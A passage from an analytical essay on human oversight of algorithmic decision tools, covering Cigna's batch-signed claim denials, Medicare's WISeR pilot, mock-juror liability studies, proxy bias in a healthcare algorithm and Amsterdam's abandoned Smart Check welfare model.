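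If a proper check takes 15 minutes, a reviewer who works eight hours without a break can check 32 cases a day. A quota of 120 cases leaves 4 minutes for each.

The reviewer could instead glance at every case for a minute and spend the remaining time on full checks. That allows about 25 full checks and leaves 95 cases with only a glance, which is sensible if a minute is enough to pick out the doubtful cases. If it isn't, 95 people get a decision that nobody has properly reviewed, although the organisation can still report that a person looked at all 120 cases.

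In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PXDX, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. An algorithm checks whether Cigna accepts the billed test or treatment for the diagnosis on the claim. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files.

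At 1.2 seconds each, reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours. At one minute each, the reviews would occupy about 15 full-time doctors for two months, and at 15 minutes each, they would occupy about 220.

The short reviews helped make the system profitable. Former executives said that denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many cheap claims. With PXDX it could afford to refuse them. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. Its staff estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would mean refusing 17,800 more claims a year and would save about $2.4 million. They also warned of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

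Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after the care, so nobody lost treatment. Patients then sued. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also disputed the 1.2-second figure and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The judge has dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a schedule in which they would argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action, so the court has yet to decide whether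 the doctors' review was adequate.

The denials may have been correct even though they were fast. Alan Muney, the former executive who led PXDX's development, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and a simple matching rule may often be right. Cigna's defence is, in effect, that a doctor doesn't need the patient's file to apply a coverage policy. But a doctor who doesn't open the file can't find the exceptions. In ProPublica's main example, Cigna refused to cover a patient's $350 blood test as unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer sided with the patient seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so it would rarely hear about such mistakes.

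### Power to override

Aged-care assessors in Australia use a digital application called the Integrated Assessment Tool and can't change its result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in October 2026 that the responsible department had administered the system unreasonably. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care, and in November called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the tool.

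The Australian government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. That should help some people, but it won't let assessors correct ordinary mistakes. An assessor may still find a mistake and be unable to act on it, whereas Cigna's doctors could in principle refuse to sign a denial but had almost no time to find a reason to.

Many organisations allow overrides but make them time-consuming. The benefits agency might require a ten-minute report whenever the caseworker clears a flagged claim, but only one click to send it to an investigator. Clearing all 350 wrongly flagged claims would then require 3,500 minutes of reports each month. The caseworker has 8,400 minutes for 500 files, so the time for checking each file would fall from about 17 minutes to just under 10, and the easiest way to recover that time would be to clear fewer claims.

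Such reports can help the agency find out what its tool gets wrong. The agency could avoid favouring one answer by asking for a two-minute note on every decision. That would leave nearly 15 minutes per file.

Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that a reviewer needs both permission and practical power to act within the time available. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola argues that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make deference rational. If so, an agency can't prevent deference just by telling its staff to think harder, because they may already be responding sensibly to those pressures.

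### Information and training

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they have something to examine. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent for automatic denial lacked even basic information about the patient, so more time per claim would have achieved little without the patient's file.

Training also depends on the organisation. General lessons about automation bias have a poor record, as described earlier, but practice on a tool's actual errors may work better. The agency already has material for this, because its investigators find out whether each claim they receive was wrong. If they told the caseworker what they found, the caseworker could learn which kinds of flag to distrust.

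The caseworker still wouldn't hear about wrong claims they had cleared, and might become steadily more lenient unless the agency also investigated a random sample of cleared claims, preferably without suspending anyone's payment.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) combine these factors into a definition of effective oversight. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

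- *Causal power* is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work provides none.
- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what might go wrong and which action would help.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Somebody who is exhausted may lack it, as may somebody whose work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
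- *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. An overseer must want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests proper weight.

The caseworker has causal power over the 500 flagged claims, but not over the 50 wrong claims the tool misses or the rule that suspends payments. Their epistemic access depends on what is in the file and whether they have time to phone an employer. Their self-control may be adequate at nine in the morning but poor by the 25th file of the day. Their intentions may stop fitting the role if the agency also judges them by how much money they recover, because protecting a household from a wrong flag then counts against them. Sterz and colleagues call this a *role conflict*.

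All the conditions are necessary, so improving one may do nothing while another is missing. Better explanations of the tool's flags might improve the caseworker's epistemic access, but they wouldn't help an assessor who has no power to change the result.

The definition is better for diagnosing problems than for predicting performance. "Sufficient" knowledge means enough to reduce the risk, so if a convincing forged payslip fools a caseworker, the caseworker lacked epistemic access by definition. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the standard vague because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. An agency would still have to measure how many errors its caseworkers catch.

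### The moral crumple zone

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. In practice, people often blame somebody who lacked one of them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the operator's expense, because the nearest human operator takes the blame when the system fails, even though they had limited control over it.

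One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the indirect reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. News coverage focused on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Elish applies the same analysis to the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, and to the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

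Elish chose famous accidents that illustrate the idea, so they show how an operator can end up blamed but not how often this happens. If a newspaper reports that the agency wrongly suspended hundreds of payments, and the agency replies that a caseworker approved each one, the caseworker is in a moral crumple zone to the extent that nobody could have done the checks in the time allowed. The concept doesn't excuse every operator, though. Blaming the caseworker is reasonable if they had time to open a file and didn't.

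### How blame and pay move the threshold

Blame also affects decisions before anything goes wrong. Suppose the caseworker thinks that a flagged claim has a probability *q* of really being wrong. Clearing a wrong claim would bring an amount of blame *B*, and investigating a correct one would bring an amount *b*. A caseworker who wants to avoid blame clears the claim only if

*qB* < (1 − *q*)*b*, or in other words *q* < *b*/(*B* + *b*)

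If the two mistakes bring equal blame, the cut-off is 50%. If wrongly clearing a claim brings nine times as much blame, the cut-off is 10%. Such an imbalance is plausible, because an overpayment can be traced to a named person's override, while a needless investigation looks like following procedure. A caseworker who knows only that the tool flagged a claim should put *q* at 30%, since 30% of its flags are right. On the same evidence, that caseworker would clear the claim if the blame were equal but send it to an investigator if the blame were nine to one.

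Blame can also produce needless overrides. If managers punish fruitless investigations nine times as heavily as wrongly cleared claims, the caseworker will clear any claim that is less than 90% likely to be wrong. A minimum override rate, which managers might set to prove that review is genuine, could have a similar effect.

Pay creates the same kind of pressure on whole organisations. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Patients there need advance approval for certain procedures, and private companies, which may use AI, review the requests. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a clinician must review every denial. But the companies can earn a share of the savings when Medicare doesn't pay, and they lose their payment for a case only if the patient wins an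 appeal.

That penalty is weak unless patients appeal often. According to a ProPublica report on a congressional inquiry, the committee's chair said members of Cigna's private Medicare plans appealed about one in five denials of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment on 16% of denials and keep it on the rest, some of which might also be wrong.

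Within weeks, the federal agency that runs Medicare wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Lena Cohen (2026) wrote that records from the pilot showed widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued to obtain the records. The Medicare agency replied that clinicians make the recommendations not to pay and that the pilot doesn't change coverage policy, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). The reply identifies who makes the decision but doesn't address the incentives of the companies that organise the clinicians' work.

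*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials defend advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the pilot states with others over the first six months. They found that epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted procedures by about 20%, with no significant change in procedures outside the pilot. Medicare wanted these reductions because the targeted procedures usually bring patients little benefit. But the totals can't show whether the patients who went without a procedure were the ones who didn't need it.

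### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Doctors can face lawsuits as well as blame at work. In 2019 Nicholson Price and colleagues suggested that US malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, even when it was good, because courts favour standard care. Fear of liability would then lead doctors to override some good advice.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether following or rejecting AI advice affects how people judge a doctor's decision. About 2,000 US adults each read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either followed the advice or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. Tacconelli, Merane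 and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose given | AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
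|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. US adults judged doctors who agreed with it more favorably, by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave. In both years, agreement had a larger effect than giving the standard dose. The effect of agreement was generally smaller among German adults, and the German physicians were more lenient overall.

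These results don't support the prediction by Price and colleagues, since doctors got no clear protection from rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care. Doctors seem to face pressure mostly to follow the AI, especially when it recommends standard care.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study that found a similar pressure on radiologists. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. Nearly three-quarters did so when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient, but this fell to a third among people told how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

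Organisations can change these judgements by changing how reviewers work with AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study, published in March 2026, with 282 mock jurors. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the extra reading reduced blame without helping the patient. In real use, it might catch some bleeds, but it also takes time.

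A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to follow a positive AI finding they believed was false, because ordering another scan is safer for the doctor. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. The radiologist would also have some reason to override an AI that found nothing and order another scan, since half of the jurors blamed the radiologist even when the AI also missed the bleed.

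None of these experiments measured what doctors do, and reading a short story is very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses. The stories also began with a harmed patient. Mock jurors never learnt about the patients whom a radiologist had spared needless treatment by rejecting false alarms, which is one reason to have a radiologist.

### Relations among the people around the tool

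Most of this research treats oversight as an interaction between one person and one tool. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relations between people. Banks draws on work by the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that professional expertise exists in networks of interaction rather than as a stock of knowledge each professional has. If so, the ability to oversee a tool also depends on those networks.

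Banks discusses three sets of relations. Professionals learn from one another, partly by disagreeing, and a confident score or a well-written answer may discourage them from asking a colleague. Professionals and developers need each other because developers may not understand how the work is done and professionals can't correct a biased model themselves. The relationship between professionals and the people they decide about also matters. In the benefits agency, a caseworker's relations might be with a colleague who has seen a similar payslip, an engineer who answers when the caseworker reports that the tool misreads payslips, and a claimant who can explain an odd address.

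The essay is a theoretical argument and does not test whether stronger relations lead to fewer errors. The two-person crews in the flight simulator described earlier missed as many problems as people working alone, which is some evidence against the idea. It isn't decisive, because the crews watched the same instruments for a short time, while Banks is mainly concerned with how people build expertise over months. An agency could test the idea by giving half of its offices a weekly hour to discuss disputed flags, then comparing how many planted errors each office caught. It would have to reduce the quota to make room for the hour.

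### Could better management solve this without new regulation?

Managers control most of the conditions described above, so a well-run organisation could improve them without waiting for legislation. Managers also know more than legislators about how long a check takes. A rule that fixed 15 minutes per case would allow too much time for a misread payslip and too little for a disputed tenancy. WISeR provides some support for relying on management, since the Medicare agency challenged its contractors within weeks, using powers it already had.

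Cigna's system was competently managed by the company's own standards. Its staff estimated the savings, noted the harm to customers and went ahead. Muney said PXDX had undoubtedly saved billions of dollars, and that having doctors review each denial would have meant hiring many more of them. A more competent manager with the same goals would have had no reason to slow the doctors down. In Australia, the Senate committee thought giving assessors the power to override would require changing the law.

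Another rule that only required a human reviewer wouldn't change much either. Many US states already required company doctors to review medical denials when Cigna was issuing them in batches, and WISeR requires a clinician to review every denial.

Whether management is enough probably depends on who pays for the reviewer's mistakes. A hospital that misses a brain bleed may have to pay damages, so it has a reason to give its radiologists enough time. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $350 test usually keeps the money. The benefits agency is closer to the insurer, because its accounts include overpayments but not a household's unpaid rent. Its managers would have a stronger reason to give the caseworker more time if an outside body could see the minutes spent per file and the share of suspensions later reversed, and could make the agency compensate households for wrongful suspensions. An appeals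 body or a court might be able to do some of this under existing law.

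## Deciding what a tool predicts and whether to use it

Before a tool produces any scores, the benefits agency and the provider have to decide what problem they want to solve, which outcome the tool should predict, what data will stand in for that outcome, and what will happen to people with high scores. Even a caseworker with ample time, full authority to override the tool and no reason to fear blame would still be checking answers to a question that other people had chosen.

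The hypothetical agency wants to lose less money to wrong claims. It could have started from a different problem, such as households that receive less than the law entitles them to. The outcome it wants to predict, called the *target*, is whether a claim contains a serious error or a false statement. Nobody knows that for most past claims, so the engineers train the tool on whether an investigator reported an error, which the agency did record. That record is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target. The agency has chosen to suspend payment during an investigation, although it could phone the claimant first.

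Proxies can be only distantly related to what an agency wants to know. Denmark pays supplements to some single people. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a tool called Really Single that is designed to predict whether claimants are in a relationship. One of its inputs is whether they have an "unusual" or "atypical" living pattern.

Checking cases one at a time can't correct such choices. Suppose that past investigators reported small paperwork errors by single parents but ignored the same errors by everyone else. The tool learns to flag single parents. The caseworker opens a flagged file, finds a real error and sends the claim to an investigator, as the rules require. Each decision may be correct, yet single parents lose income over errors that are ignored in other households. The evidence of unequal treatment is in the 9,500 claims that the caseworker never sees. Even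 a caseworker who suspected the problem could only clear individual claims and couldn't change the training data or the rule on suspensions.

Engineers distinguish verification, checking that a system was built correctly, from validation, checking that it was the right system to build. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a healthcare algorithm whose developers were explicitly concerned about bias but didn't see that their choice of proxy was hiding it.

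### Healthcare cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked primary care doctors to consider everybody above the 55th percentile.

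The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked the scores against costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against patients' health instead. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. The tool predicted cost accurately, but it understated Black patients' needs because their care cost about $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same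 number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that Black patients got less care because of discrimination, mistrust, and barriers such as transport and work.

To measure the effect, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because this simulation relied on patients' actual health, which no hospital knows in advance, the researchers also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted.

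| Target | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in top 3% | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicts chronic conditions is somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but it selects nearly twice the share of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues think a developer could justify any of the three targets. This seemingly technical choice largely determined who got help.

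Doctors corrected very little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, which limited the doctors' choices. But a doctor who considers one patient at a time also can't see that white patients tend to be healthier than Black patients with the same score.

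The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is one of the better examples of a technical fix, since they changed only the target and kept the inputs and the training method. However, making the cost predictions more accurate would have left the bias in place.

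The new target is still a proxy. Doctors can record chronic conditions only in patients they see, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate how ill they were. The repair also kept the hospital's assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme.

### Five abstraction traps

In programming, *abstraction* means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it, which makes software easier to build and reuse. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction misleads people who want to build fair tools, because fairness is a property of a whole court system or labour market and nobody can establish it by examining the tool alone. They describe five traps that people building such tools can fall into.

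- The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. A developer might promise that a court's risk score will keep racial disparity below some limit, but the promise fails if judges follow the score for some defendants and not for others.
- The *portability trap* is reusing a tool where it doesn't fit. A score that predicts healthcare costs may suit an insurer setting next year's budget, but it misleads a hospital that is choosing whom to help.
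- The *formalism trap* is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. A claimant who loses a payment without a hearing has a complaint about procedure, even if the agency's error rates are equal for every group.
- The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how people will change their behaviour in response to the tool. If claimants learn that having several past addresses raises their score, some may stop reporting moves.
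- The *solutionism trap* is failing to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. If most wrong claims come from a confusing question about income, rewriting the form might prevent more errors than a tool could catch.

UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns these into questions for developers, such as whether a technology will devalue things that nobody can quantify.

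Selbst and colleagues argue that these traps exist but don't measure how often developers fall into them. They also accept that a tool designed around one court's judges and local law can't simply be moved to another court, so a public body that follows their advice gives up much of the saving from buying a standard product.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair tool. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and it wanted to do better than the Dutch national government, which had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents faced false accusations over six years, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check together, and the city gave them several versions of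 the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents their findings, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives more technical detail.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over screening the applications, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

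The designers chose a type of model that staff could inspect. It used 15 inputs, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision. Staff also received training and written instructions to counter automation bias.

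The city was less careful about the model's target. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label it admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

In 2022 the city tested the first model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

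The engineers then *reweighted* the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which investigators had found problems with non-Western applicants and more weight to cases in which they had cleared such applicants. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, but it did not remove the gap between men and women, and it increased the gap between full-time parents and other people. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

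The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders. At the council's urging, the city reduced the number of inputs and removed age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The city went ahead despite the council's argument that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

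The pilot took place in 2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports) and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but mostly increased it. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also returned in the other direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

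Some of the team wanted another 12 months to refine the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with such a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Would more engineering have saved Smart Check?

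Some of the faults look fixable. Lighthouse Reports think the threshold for a flag was too low, because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The engineers had reweighted the data only by nationality, and men were still at a disadvantage in the tests afterwards, so the correction alone doesn't account for the reversal between men and women. The applicants may have been different, or the numbers too small. If, for example, 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% gap would mean about 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven. (If the model wrongly flagged many more people than this, chance would be a less likely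 explanation.)

In the pilot, passing a bias test on old applications was a poor guide to what happened with new ones. The city learned this through good management rather than good modelling, because it had decided in advance what to measure and was prepared to stop. The pilot doesn't prove that technical correction is futile, since another year of work might have produced a better model.

The case also does not show that applicants are better off with caseworkers. Published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers assessed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them, which would have left the city unable to compare the two. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping it, the city chose to return to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on that bias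 but has postponed it several times.

A more accurate model would not have resolved the Participation Council's objection, because the proportion of fraudulent applications would still have been about 3%. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but hadn't applied. This would change both what the tool predicts and what the city does after a high score. Someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated. The city would still be profiling residents, though, which some people would oppose whatever the purpose.

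Researchers disagree about when to give up on a tool. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts argues that preventing discrimination requires dealing with its deeper causes, but finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud. In an October 2023 letter, Amsterdam's executive wrote that it knew about the risk of bias but considered a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has since ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

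### Is consultation worth the trouble?

Before a tool scores anyone, the people who may be subject to it can object to the problem it is meant to solve, the outcome it predicts or the action its scores would lead to. Critics call this kind of participation slow, unrepresentative or symbolic, and Amsterdam's experience provides some evidence on each criticism.

Smart Check ran for more than four years, and the Participation Council was involved for only about six months, so participation wasn't what made the project slow. The elected city council learnt of the pilot only in the month officials had originally scheduled it for. A deadline can also limit delay. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the ordinance that set up a successor to the Participation Council, gives the new body six weeks to respond to a request for advice, with one extension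 of up to four weeks. The executive may ignore late advice.

The second charge is partly right. Fifteen people can't speak for about 35,000 welfare recipients, and people who volunteer for committees are rarely typical. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too emotional about the benefits system ever to support the project. But a committee doesn't have to be a statistical sample to know things that officials don't, such as what a home visit is like. A city can also run a survey to find out how many recipients share an objection. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, from openresearch.amsterdam, compares such methods. Panels can study a tool in depth but involve few people, surveys reach many people but often give them little influence, and informal interviews in parks and community centres can reach people who would never volunteer.

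The charge of symbolism fits Amsterdam best. The council changed the model's inputs but couldn't change the decision to test it. The city's guidelines later described the council's input as "valuable" without mentioning that the council had advised the city to stop. In January 2024 the city abolished the council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explained that an evaluation had found the system wasn't working properly, and did not link the abolition to Smart Check.

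The new rules address some of these weaknesses. The executive must explicitly weigh advice that arrives on time, and must provide staff to explain policy and help write the advice. It must also try to divide the seats equally between recipients and organisations that represent them, and to recruit members from different backgrounds and districts. But the executive appoints the members, bars anyone who served on the old council, and can still reject the new council's advice. Such a body could block a tool only if the city needed its formal approval before adopting it, and many people would object to giving an unelected committee a veto over elected leaders. A weaker rule could require the city to publish the advice in full and answer it before any pilot begins. If Amsterdam had done this in March 2022, the elected council could have debated proportionality a year before the pilot.

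### Notice and appeal

People can challenge a tool's role in their own case only if they know it was used. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a major European city where an automated system put hundreds of welfare recipients under investigation each year, few of whom realised that it had scored them. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, studied the ten largest Dutch municipalities and concluded that they provide too little information about their use of algorithms. Eight of the ten also missed the legal deadline for answering the organisation's request for documents.

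Public registers help journalists and advocates more than applicants, who have to know that a register exists and look up the right tool. They can also be misleading. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly says that the tool is out of use. But it still lists as an advantage that the model can assess applications better than a member of staff, which the pilot had failed to show.

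There is little evidence on whether appeals reach the people a tool has harmed, and the clearest figures come from health insurance. At the rates given earlier for Cigna's Medicare plans, 100 denials of advance approval lead to about 20 appeals, of which 16 succeed. The 80 patients who didn't appeal probably had weaker cases on average. But if even a quarter of their denials were wrong, 20 patients would have been wrongly denied without appealing, more than the 16 who won.

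Welfare claimants may be even less likely to appeal, because they depend on the agency they would be challenging. One person told Amnesty International that being investigated for benefits fraud in Denmark was like "sitting at the end of the gun", as GIJN reports. The Black patients whom the hospital's algorithm ranked too low had no refusal to appeal, because nobody had considered them for the programme. A household under investigation may have to wait for a formal decision before it can appeal, while its rent falls due.

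Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily change the policy behind the decision either. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a Dutch single mother, learnt that a neighbour who worked for the welfare office had been secretly watching her home. The office had cut off her benefits because of visits from a male friend. She went to court and won, but Dutch policy still gave investigators wide powers to look into recipients' private lives.

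Appeals are more useful for correcting a tool if the agency examines them together. Ten successful appeals by single parents with the same kind of payslip could reveal a bad proxy that a caseworker would miss in any one file. The agency also needs to learn about people who don't appeal, and could have an independent reviewer check a random sample of uncontested suspensions each month. If many of those suspensions turned out to be wrong, the agency would know that a low appeal rate didn't mean households had accepted its decisions.

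## Analysing hazards across the whole decision system

The benefits agency can also harm households while every part of it meets its targets. Suppose the caseworker sends 260 of the 500 flagged claims to investigators each month, of which 140 are wrong and 120 are correct. The agency funds the investigators to close 200 cases a month, and they do. The payment office suspends each payment on the day of the referral, as its rules require. The queue therefore grows by 60 cases a month. After half a year, 360 claims are waiting, and a new referral takes nearly eight weeks to reach an investigator. If the provider improved the tool to catch another 40 wrong claims a month, the queue would grow faster, and households with correct claims would wait even longer.

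*System safety*, a branch of engineering, studies this sort of problem. Its central claim is that harm can arise even when every component meets its specification, because safety depends on how the components interact. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is that a household with a correct claim has no income while it waits. Testing the tool, timing the caseworker and auditing the payment office separately could not reveal this hazard.

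Kroll and colleagues illustrate the claim with the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. They say investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure by the operators. This is open to dispute, because an international review in 1992 criticised some of the operators' actions. It also criticised the control rods, which could briefly speed up the reaction when operators inserted them to stop it. The rods' specification was therefore dangerous, even if the rods met it.

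### The Boeing 737 MAX

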